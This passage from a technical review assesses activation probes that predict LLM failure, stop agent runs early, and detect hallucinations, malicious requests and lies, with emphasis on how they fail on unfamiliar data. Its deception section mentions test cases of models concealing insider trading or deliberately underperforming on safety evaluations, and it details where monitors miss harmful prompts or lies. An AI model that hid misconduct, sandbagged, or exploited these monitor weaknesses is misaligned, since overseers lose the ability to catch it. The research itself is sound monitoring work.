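A model can also state its chance of being right, which requires no access to activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared such statements with a probe based on the difference between mean activations before correct and wrong answers. They trained the probe on trivia questions. On three other sets of factual questions, it beat both stated confidence and classifiers based on the question's text, leading the better of the two by 4 to 22 AUROC points. About 160 training examples were enough for a robust result. A text-based classifier did slightly better than the probe on the trivia questions, and no method predicted success well on GSM8K.

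Stated confidence did much better in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which asked gpt-oss-120b for its chance of solving competition mathematics problems in one attempt. Its estimates before answering predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.773 for the benchmark's own difficulty ratings. Its estimates after answering had an AUROC of 0.885, but on a different set of problems, so the increase does not measure how much seeing the answer helped.

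Asking the model for an estimate before it answered took about 340 tokens per problem, or 2% of the 18,200 that a direct attempt used. The share would be much larger for a short factual answer. The model also gave no usable number for 94 of 423 problems, mostly because the reply reached its length limit first, whereas a probe always returns a score. The quality of the estimates also varied by subject, and those made after the answer had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.61 on two sets of biology questions.

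Yang and colleagues then tested whether the estimates could guide the use of more compute-intensive methods. Besides attempting the task directly, the same model could correct its own work repeatedly, divide the task among a planner, an executor and a reviewer, or run as several agents that discuss the task.

| Policy | Problems solved | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
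| Self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Discussion | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Direct attempt if confidence is at least 70%, otherwise self-correction | 78.0% | 45,000 |

The confidence rule beat a policy of letting the model choose a method based on the problem text, which solved 73.8% of problems with 71,300 tokens. But the rule used only 5% fewer tokens than applying self-correction to every problem, and it solved slightly fewer problems.

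The estimates predicted poorly which of the more compute-intensive methods would help. Yang and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over thresholds and is close to the share of positive cases for random guessing. At least one of these methods rescued 36% of the problems, and the confidence score predicted which ones with an area of 0.77. The planner, executor and reviewer were the successful method that used the least compute on 8.8% of problems, and the area for predicting these was only 0.17. For the 4.2% that only the discussion solved, it was 0.10. Both values are above chance, but a system that acted on them would send many problems to the wrong method. A problem with low confidence may need a second look or several agents, or it may be one that no available method can solve.

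### Stopping an agent's run at successive rounds

An agent's run offers more chances to act on a prediction because it has many rounds, and in each one the agent acts and its environment responds. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a gate at each of the first six rounds. At each gate, a linear probe uses the activation at the last token of the agent's latest action to predict whether the run will fail. If the probe's score is above the gate's threshold, the system stops the run.

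Stopping a run that would have succeeded is the more serious mistake, so the operator chooses a target recall, the share of would-be successes that must pass every gate. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds on labelled runs, using a confidence bound to allow for small samples. Suppose 100 successful runs reach a gate. If the threshold stops one of them, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 95.3% of such runs would pass in future. If it stops two, the bound falls to 93.8%, so a gate with a 95% target can stop only one of the 100.

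The recall of the whole system depends on both the target for each gate and whether the gates stop the same runs. If two gates each stop 2% of successful runs, 98% survive if the gates stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers tried six targets at each of the six gates, or 46,656 combinations, on a separate set of tasks. Among the combinations whose overall recall was at least two percentage points above the operator's choice, they selected the one that saved the most tokens.

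This margin does not guarantee the chosen recall. In repeated tests on one model and environment, up to four of 20 repetitions fell below the target. A formal guarantee requires a separate set of runs that was not used in the selection. That set must contain at least ln(0.05)/ln(recall) successful runs, even if the gates stop none of them. This minimum is 149 for 98% recall and 299 for 99%.

Ruan and colleagues tested the system on TextCraft, where an agent makes items by following multi-step recipes, and WebShop, where it finds and buys a product that matches a request. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits of the data. The scores combine activations with simple measures of the agent's behaviour.

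| Environment and model | One gate, 90% recall | Six gates, 90% recall | Six gates, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

Six gates saved more than the best single gate in every case because the best time to stop varied. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. The savings also varied across data splits, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points for the 41.5% in the last row.

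When behaviour alone, including the mean log-probability of the agent's actions, replaced the activations, the saving at 95% recall fell from 41.6% to 9.9% for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop. Adding behaviour to the activations did not help. However, the behavioural score did not include the task text, so it is unclear whether the activations indicated a failing run or a difficult request.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

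*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can have a high AUROC without distinguishing successful runs of a task from failed ones. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on the easy task and once on the hard one. A predictor that hasn't observed any of the runs gives every run of the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9.

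There are ten failures and ten successes, so AUROC compares 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the failure is on the easy task and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18 pairs, both runs are on the same task and have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because every run has the same score.

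In general,

pooled AUROC = w·(AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w)·(AUROC between tasks)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 18% in the example but only about 0.07% in a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. In the larger set, raising the within-task AUROC from guessing to perfection would raise the pooled figure by less than 0.0004. Pooled AUROC is therefore almost useless for deciding whether a monitor can identify a failing run.

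Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used that larger set to test linear probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while the models fixed software bugs. They measured activations at four depths after one, three, five and ten turns. The mean AUROC within a task was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data ruled out a value above about 0.55, but not a weak signal such as 0.53. A baseline that used only the run's length up to that point had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every turn measured, but it was also at chance within tasks.

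The same problem affects predictions about a single reasoned answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so w is zero and their results cannot show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

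The objection doesn't undermine Lugoloobi and colleagues' use of a probe, because an operator choosing a model for a question wants to know how difficult the question is, and a score computed before the answer is the same for every attempt. The objection matters much more when a probe is used to stop an agent partway through a run. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of each training and test split, which prevents a probe from memorising tasks, but the probe could still learn which kinds of task are hard. They ran each task four or eight times, so they could have compared runs of the same task, but they do not report doing so.

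The failures of Ruan and colleagues' agents, which had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, may still have been easier to predict than those of the software agents. Across 17 models in another of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' datasets, failures were easier to predict within a task for weaker models. Predictors based on behaviour had an AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The rise on WebShop from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third also suggests that the probe detected something that happened during the run, since the agent had already read the request by the first round. But some runs had ended by the third round, so the two figures describe different groups of runs.

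### The net saving after mistaken stops

Suppose an operator starts 1,000 runs of 10,000 tokens each, and 400 would succeed if allowed to finish. The gates let 90% of these continue, so they stop 40 runs by mistake. They also stop 360 of the 600 runs that would fail. If every stop comes after 2,000 tokens, the operator saves 400 × 8,000, or 3.2 million tokens, which is 32% of the total.

The operator also has only 360 successes instead of 400. The cost of each success falls from 25,000 tokens to about 18,900, a net saving of 24%. With s as the share of tokens saved and r as the recall,

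net saving = 1 − (1 − s)/r

The net saving is positive only if s is greater than 1 − r. At 90% recall, the best TextCraft saving falls from 60.2% to 55.8%, and the weakest WebShop saving from 24.7% to 16.3%. In ALFWorld, a third environment, the gates for Qwen3-1.7B saved 4.3% of tokens at a measured recall of 96.0%, for a net saving of 0.3%.

This calculation assumes that the operator can replace a lost success with one on any other task. If the operator needs the original tasks done, it has to retry all 400 stopped runs, because it can't tell which 40 would have succeeded. The result then depends on what the score detects. If the score detects only hard tasks, a retry has the same 10% chance of success as the stopped run. If all tasks are equally hard and the score detects runs that have gone wrong, a retry has the usual 40% chance.

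| Policy | Tokens | Successes | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every run | 10.0 million | 400 | 25,000 |
| Stop 400 runs | 6.8 million | 360 | 18,900 |
| Stop and retry, score detects hard tasks | 10.8 million | 400 | 27,000 |
| Stop and retry, score detects failing runs | 10.8 million | 520 | 20,800 |

If a score detects only how hard a task is, stopping and retrying is worse than letting every run finish. The operator would do better to estimate difficulty before the run, which would also save the first 2,000 tokens.

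Training the probes adds a fixed overhead, for which Ruan and colleagues used 800 labelled runs per model and environment. In this example, generating those runs would use 8 million tokens, which the operator would recover after about 3,300 runs at a net saving of 24%. Using existing logs would reduce the number of new tokens needed. The study did not measure retries, waiting time or the overhead of extracting activations on a live server.

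Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded software runs to find out how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to increase the number of tasks an agent solves with a fixed number of tokens. Stopping runs after five turns helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Choosing tasks by expected success and token use helped far more. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 167 tasks when the order came from the success rates of another model, Laguna, and 53 when the system took the tasks in turn. That ranking relied on Laguna's earlier attempts at the same tasks and their known average token use, which an operator would not have for new work.

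## How detectors of hallucination, malicious requests and deception fare on unfamiliar data

A probe that seems to predict failing runs may only have learned which tasks are hard. Detectors of hallucinations, malicious requests and lies can similarly rely on a subject or format that most of the positive training examples share. Such a probe can score well but may then fail on data where that subject or format no longer coincides with the positive label.

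### When topic and label coincide

Suppose each activation has two entries. The first encodes the topic (2 for chemistry, −2 for cooking), and the second encodes intent (1 for harmful, −1 for harmless). In the training data, every harmful request is about chemistry and every harmless one is about cooking, so the only activations are (2, 1) and (−2, −1).

If training starts with all weights at zero, both kinds of example push w in the direction (2, 1). The weight on topic is therefore always twice the weight on intent, because the model represents topic more strongly. With w = (2, 1) and a threshold of zero, the probe classifies all its training data correctly. The table adds the two kinds of request absent from the training data.

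| Request | Activation | Raw score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, chemistry | (2, 1) | 5 | Flagged |
| Harmless, chemistry | (2, −1) | 3 | Flagged wrongly |
| Harmful, cooking | (−2, 1) | −3 | Missed |
| Harmless, cooking | (−2, −1) | −5 | Passed |

This probe's performance depends on the mix of requests it receives. In a service for chemists, harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones 3. The AUROC is 1, but the probe flags all of them unless the threshold is raised to 4. If the traffic instead consists of harmless chemistry questions and requests for help with poisoning a meal, every harmless request scores above every harmful one. The AUROC is 0, and no threshold can catch a harmful request without also flagging every harmless one. With all four kinds of request in equal numbers, the AUROC is 0.75.

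### Hallucination detectors outside their training data

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucination was correlated with task in RAGTruth, a widely used dataset. Models used supplied material to answer questions, write summaries and turn structured data into prose, and human annotators marked which responses contained hallucinations. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the data-to-text responses contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

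A rule that labels all data-to-text responses, and only those, as hallucinations has an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares the model's attention to the supplied text with the influence of its stored knowledge, scored between 0.733 and 0.746. Semantic entropy probes scored 0.714, and SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes activations as input, scored 0.704. The detectors performed much worse within each task.

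| Task | ReDeEP | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarising | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| Data to text | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| All three together | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a separate linear probe could distinguish them perfectly from the other prompts. The hallucination detectors could therefore have relied on the format, though this doesn't prove that they did. The linear hallucination probe retained some signal within every task, so the format cannot explain all of its performance.

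Dubanowska and colleagues trained five hallucination detectors on RAGTruth and found that they performed close to chance on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.514, and the other four detectors scored between 0.485 and 0.552. Detectors trained on SQuAD also performed close to chance on RAGTruth. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but researchers tune its settings on labelled data. On another set of responses, it scored 0.62 when they tuned it on that set and 0.50 when they tuned it on RAGTruth.

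### Six domains and a transfer matrix

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a broader test on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their detector uses individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Each neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the length of the weight vector that carries its output to the residual stream. A logistic regression learns to predict wrong answers from these scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, leaving a small set of neurons.

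The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the five models, for classifiers each trained on one of six domains and tested on all six. Rows show the training domain and columns show the test domain.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
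| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The mean is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. The classifiers could barely detect errors in code even after training on it, but the means for the other five domains are similar, at 0.82 and 0.59.

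Transfer was best between law and science, reaching 0.873 in one direction for Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains require structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple-choice tests, whereas the general-knowledge questions have free-text answers and the moral ones ask for a judgment between two options. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

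Some classifiers did worse than chance on a new domain. For Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually gave correct answers a higher risk score than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that the same neurons have conflicting roles in different domains, but answer bias could produce the same result. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often in one domain and "no" too often in another, so that most of its errors are wrong yeses in the first and wrong noes in the second. A classifier that learned in the first domain to give "yes" answers a high risk score would then tend to score correct answers as riskier than wrong ones in the second.

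The study also defines "hallucination" very broadly, as any wrong answer, including a misjudged sentiment in a financial sentence or a missed vulnerability in a program. Some samples were small, with only 26 test cases in one combination. The choice of neurons was also unstable. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, an average of 47% of the neurons selected in at least one run were selected in both. Some of the loss may therefore come from this sparse method. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to indicate errors without causing them.

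### Learned prompts and a mixture of datasets

Training a probe on more than one dataset might prevent it from learning the peculiarities of any single one. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran a small test of this with Gemma 3 12B. They trained detectors on two of three datasets (trivia questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions) and tested them on the third.

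| Test set left out of training | Linear probe | Prompt embedding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

A prompt embedding probe adds a few learned vectors to the model's input, as if they were extra tokens, and trains them together with a linear probe. On familiar data, it beat the ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.11. On unfamiliar data, the only clear improvement was on trivia. Mrykhin and Malykh attribute the poor transfer to differences in answer format and type of error. With only two training sets, the results don't rule out that a wider mixture would work.

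The inserted vectors also remove most of the saving in computation. In six of the nine combinations they worked best at the beginning of the input, where they change every later activation. An operator who doesn't want them to affect the answer has to run the model over the text a second time, which takes as much computation as a text monitor of the same size.

### Better transfer between more similar datasets

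Two other detectors transferred better in their developers' tests. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how each layer changes the residual stream instead of using the stream's value directly. For each token, it compares the distribution of the layer's attention over the tokens in the context with a second distribution, which measures how far the layer's update to the stream points towards each of those tokens' vectors. A large difference suggests that the update came mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward part. The method averages this difference over tokens to get one number per layer, and a small neural network turns these numbers into a risk score.

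The comparison with every token vector takes about 1.3 × 10^9 operations per token at the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B, with 1,000 tokens in the context. That is 80,000 times as many as a linear probe needs, but only 1% of the model's own computation.

On Gemma-2, AUROC fell by an average of 8.6% from familiar to unfamiliar datasets for the ICR Probe, 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes, so the ICR Probe's advantage over the older methods is small. All three lost far less than the detectors in the RAGTruth and six-domain tests, which suggests that the choice of datasets mattered more than the method.

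The four datasets were HaluEval, HotpotQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which all consist of factual questions with mostly short answers. HaluEval and HotpotQA are especially similar, because HaluEval's question-answering part is built from HotpotQA. On Llama-3, a probe trained on HotpotQA scored 0.778 on HaluEval, slightly higher than the 0.760 of a probe trained on HaluEval. Transfer to TriviaQA was much worse. Probes trained on the other three datasets scored between 0.566 and 0.629 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.733 for a probe trained on it.

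In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) describe CLAP, which feeds the activations of all layers at the last token of the response, as a sequence, into a small transformer. They tested it on 20 pairs of training and test sets, drawn from five sets of, again, short factual questions. Three of the five came from Wikidata, a public database, with questions about a city's country, a player's date of birth or a film's cast.

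The CLAP paper reports most of its results as gains over other probes. CLAP improved on a probe of the last layer by 0.9% to 6.3%, depending on the model. For two of the five models, it did slightly worse than a simple method that trains a probe on every layer and uses the most confident one for each response. It beat semantic entropy probes by 15% to 45%. Together with the larger drop that Zhang and colleagues measured, this casts doubt on the earlier finding that semantic entropy probes generalise especially well.

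A detector can show a relative gain and still perform poorly. Suresh and colleagues give absolute figures for two of the transfers on Llama-7B, in which CLAP scored 0.574 and 0.558 on the questions about cities. The next table compares transfer results across the studies.

| Detector and model | Training and test data | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-2-7B | Three document-based tasks, then SQuAD | 0.795 | 0.514 |
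| Selected neurons, five models | Six domains | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| CLAP, Llama-7B | Trivia, then questions about cities | 0.820 | 0.574 |
| ICR Probe, Llama-3-8B | Four sets of factual questions | 0.764 | 0.685 |
| ICR Probe, Qwen2.5-7B | Four sets of factual questions | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Without the two transfers between HaluEval and HotpotQA, the last two means fall to 0.669 and 0.703. Both are still clearly above chance, so some of what these probes detect carries over between sets of factual questions. But the CLAP results show that similar questions don't guarantee good transfer. The studies used different models and methods, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the distance between datasets.

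### Harmless prompts that look malicious

Detectors of malicious requests have an easier target than hallucination detectors because the evidence is in the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activation at each prompt's last token, using up to 500 prompts from each dataset. Accuracy was nearly always above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the researchers found that such detectors can still fail badly.

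The researchers then trained the classifiers on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, mixed with one of two sets of malicious prompts, and tested them on datasets not used in training. Across seven models, the classifiers caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench. They wrongly flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. One classifier for Llama-3.1-70B flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly (5.4%) than of the malicious prompts in AdvBench (0.4%).

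The format of the training data may explain this result. The malicious prompts used to train that classifier were questions from ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones were mostly instructions. AdvBench contains malicious instructions. A classifier that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would do very well on the training mixture and label nearly all of AdvBench harmless.

To test for such cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts to remove the harmful content but keep the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Gemma-3-4B, a classifier trained on Dolly and AdvBench classified all the original test prompts correctly but wrongly flagged 72.5% of the harmless rewrites. Across all combinations of models and datasets, the classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites.

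GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts. The table shows how many harmless prompts the classifiers flagged at each stage when the harmless training examples came from Alpaca.

| Model and source of malicious prompts | Content replaced, form kept | Form changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
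| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 63.5% | 0% |

The classifiers clearly relied on form, since changing it removed most of the false alarms. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Paraphrasing would remove this odd wording along with the instruction format, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

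The classifiers also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached accuracies of 84% to 100% on the original datasets. A high score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects more than wording, although this doesn't prove that the probes used the same words. Even activations from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, gave accuracies of 94% to 98%.

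The evidence from Wang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that this weakness is inherent in probing. The training data did not push the classifiers to rely on harmful meaning rather than form. When asked directly whether the prompts were safe, the same three models labelled at least 96.5% of them correctly, which suggests that the models can compute information about harm that these probes failed to use. That test used the original datasets, though, and the models might also have mislabelled the rewritten prompts.

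### Probes for different kinds of lie

Researchers who study deception usually have to instruct a model to lie. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. Every deceptive example in such data comes with an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

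Despite this risk, the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues transferred well to more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false positives on chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. These results are much better than those of the hallucination detectors, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered the probes insufficient as a robust defence. The threshold controls false alarms only on ordinary chats, so honest responses about insider trading could score higher and set off more alarms.

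*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader test, had less encouraging results. It covers seven datasets of lies and honest responses from four open models. The lies differ in what they are about and in the model's reason for lying. The detection methods, which included probes, consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Probes would be most useful for these lies, because a text monitor has little evidence to use.

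Simple changes in wording can also make a detector of false statements fail. Dubanowska and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that the accuracy of one such detector, SAPLMA, fell to chance on negated sentences. SAPLMA's developers had presented it as evidence that a model's internal state reveals when the model is lying, but it may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation", which matches truth as long as the training set has few negations.

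### Which remedies have evidence behind them

More varied training data should help if it breaks the correlation between the label and the cue. In the toy example, suppose the developer adds harmless chemistry requests and harmful cooking requests, so that all four kinds are equally common. The examples' effects on the topic weight now cancel out, while every example increases the intent weight. The probe learns w = (0, 1), up to a positive factor, and classifies every request correctly. Adding harmless gardening requests would not have the same effect, because every chemistry request in the training data would still be harmful.

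The evidence fits this distinction. Mrykhin and Malykh added a second dataset with a different format and kind of error, but transfer remained poor. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe, trained on closely matched pairs of messages, did much better on outside datasets. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe, trained with harmless security questions, flagged 6.7% of new ones, far below the 40% to 80% flagged on XSTest. The prompts and models differ, so the comparison is rough. Neither study trained the same probe with and without these examples, which would be the direct test.

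Controls for surface cues are useful mainly for finding the problem. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive rule based on features of the dataset and with a simple linear probe, then testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning. They also recommend checking how it handles negation and whether it can locate the incorrect part of an answer. The rule based on task type needs no activations and would have immediately revealed the weakness of the RAGTruth scores.

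Many of the tests also changed the meaning of the label, which may partly explain the poor results. In RAGTruth, a hallucination conflicts with the supplied text or lacks support in it. In TriviaQA, it is a wrong fact, and in GSM8K it is usually a mistake in reasoning. A probe could detect one of these perfectly and still miss the others. This is a good objection to the claim that probes fail to detect a single thing called hallucination, and Dubanowska and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers study narrower, clearly defined kinds. The ICR Probe and the high-stakes probe had better results, which are consistent with this explanation. The ICR Probe's four datasets all concern factual answers, and GPT-4o applied one definition to both the training and test data of the high-stakes probe.

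However, detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar data even when the label keeps the same meaning. CLAP's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the questions in its training and test sets all had short factual answers. The malicious prompts in AdvBench are also malicious in the same ordinary sense as those in the training data.

An operator could instead train a separate detector for each domain, as Vaddi and Vaddi recommend. The main expense is labelling examples for each domain. The operator also needs a way to tell which domain a new question belongs to.

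### A lost ranking or a shifted threshold

Before fixing a failing detector, an operator has to know whether it still ranks positive cases above negative ones. If it does, a new threshold is enough. Otherwise, the detector needs different weights.

In most of the hallucination results, the detector fails to rank hallucinations above correct outputs, and changing the threshold would not fix this because AUROC does not depend on one. No threshold can make a detector with an AUROC of 0.51 useful across the data as a whole. An AUROC of 0.21 means that the ranking is partly reversed, and multiplying every detector score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.79. But the operator would need labelled examples from the new domain to discover this, and those would be enough to start training a new probe.

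Guan and colleagues' mean probe, described earlier, ranked the test responses well, but its threshold had shifted, so it raised about four times as many false alarms as intended.

The malicious-prompt results don't show how well the classifiers rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold and no AUROCs. The classifier flagged all the original AdvBench prompts and 72.5% of their harmless rewrites, but the originals may still have scored higher than the rewrites, as harmful chemistry requests do in the toy example. These two figures are compatible with any AUROC from 0.275 to 1. In the tests on new datasets, one classifier for Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. At least a tenth of the harmless prompts therefore scored above every malicious one, so the AUROC for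 that pair of datasets is at most 0.90 and could be much lower.

A small labelled sample from the new traffic can usually distinguish the two failures. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, a detector that scores cases at random will have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so a result of 0.8 is good evidence that the detector still tends to rank positive cases above negative ones. Calculating the AUROC within each topic or task is also worthwhile, because a pooled figure can hide the loss of that ranking within one of them, as ReDeEP's did for the data-to-text responses.

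If a detector still ranks risky cases above harmless ones on the new data, resetting its threshold requires only harmless examples, but a strict target requires many. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 harmless cases with none above the threshold. If the detector no longer ranks cases correctly, fixing it requires labelled examples of both kinds. Perhaps not many are needed if the original probe is a reasonable starting point, since 32 were enough to improve the high-stakes probe.

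## Using a detector built on one model to judge another

A detector that works on new data may still fail on a new model. The claim that a probe "generalises to new models" can mean three things. The probe may work when its home model, the one whose activations it was trained on, processes another model's text. It may work when an operator applies its weights to a different model's activations. Or it may still work after its home model is fine-tuned or compressed. Success in one of these cases is weak evidence of success in the others.

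### Scoring names and dates in long answers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination detector and tests it on text from other models. Long answers often mix true and invented details, so the detector scores entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole answers. To get labels, the researchers had models answer factual questions at length. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities and searched the web for evidence of each one. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude judged it unsupported or found too little information to decide.

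These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if a fifth of all entities were wrong, about 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. The test labels have the same noise as the training labels, so the published AUROCs partly measure agreement with Claude's mistakes.

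A linear probe placed 95% of the way through the model's layers scores each token as the model writes it. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Suppose the tokens of "14 May 1934" score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, and only the year is wrong. The entity then scores 0.80. Ordinary cross-entropy would penalise the probe heavily for the low scores on "14" and "May", with losses of 3.0 and 2.3, although neither token is an error. Training therefore shifts gradually to a loss based only on the highest score in each entity. In this example, that loss is 0.22.

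A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the layers before the probe. The adapters usually improve detection, but they change the model's activations and can change its answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity here rises as the probability of the chosen token falls.

| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
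|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. But on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy scored 0.938 on trivia, compared with 0.918 for the linear probe, and semantic entropy was slightly ahead of the probe on mathematics. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the number of short examples.

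Even the LoRA probe caught only 72% of hallucinated entities in LongFact at a 10% false positive rate. Obeso and colleagues also used the probes to stop an answer when any token's score crossed a threshold. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully this way, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production.

### Reading answers from four other models

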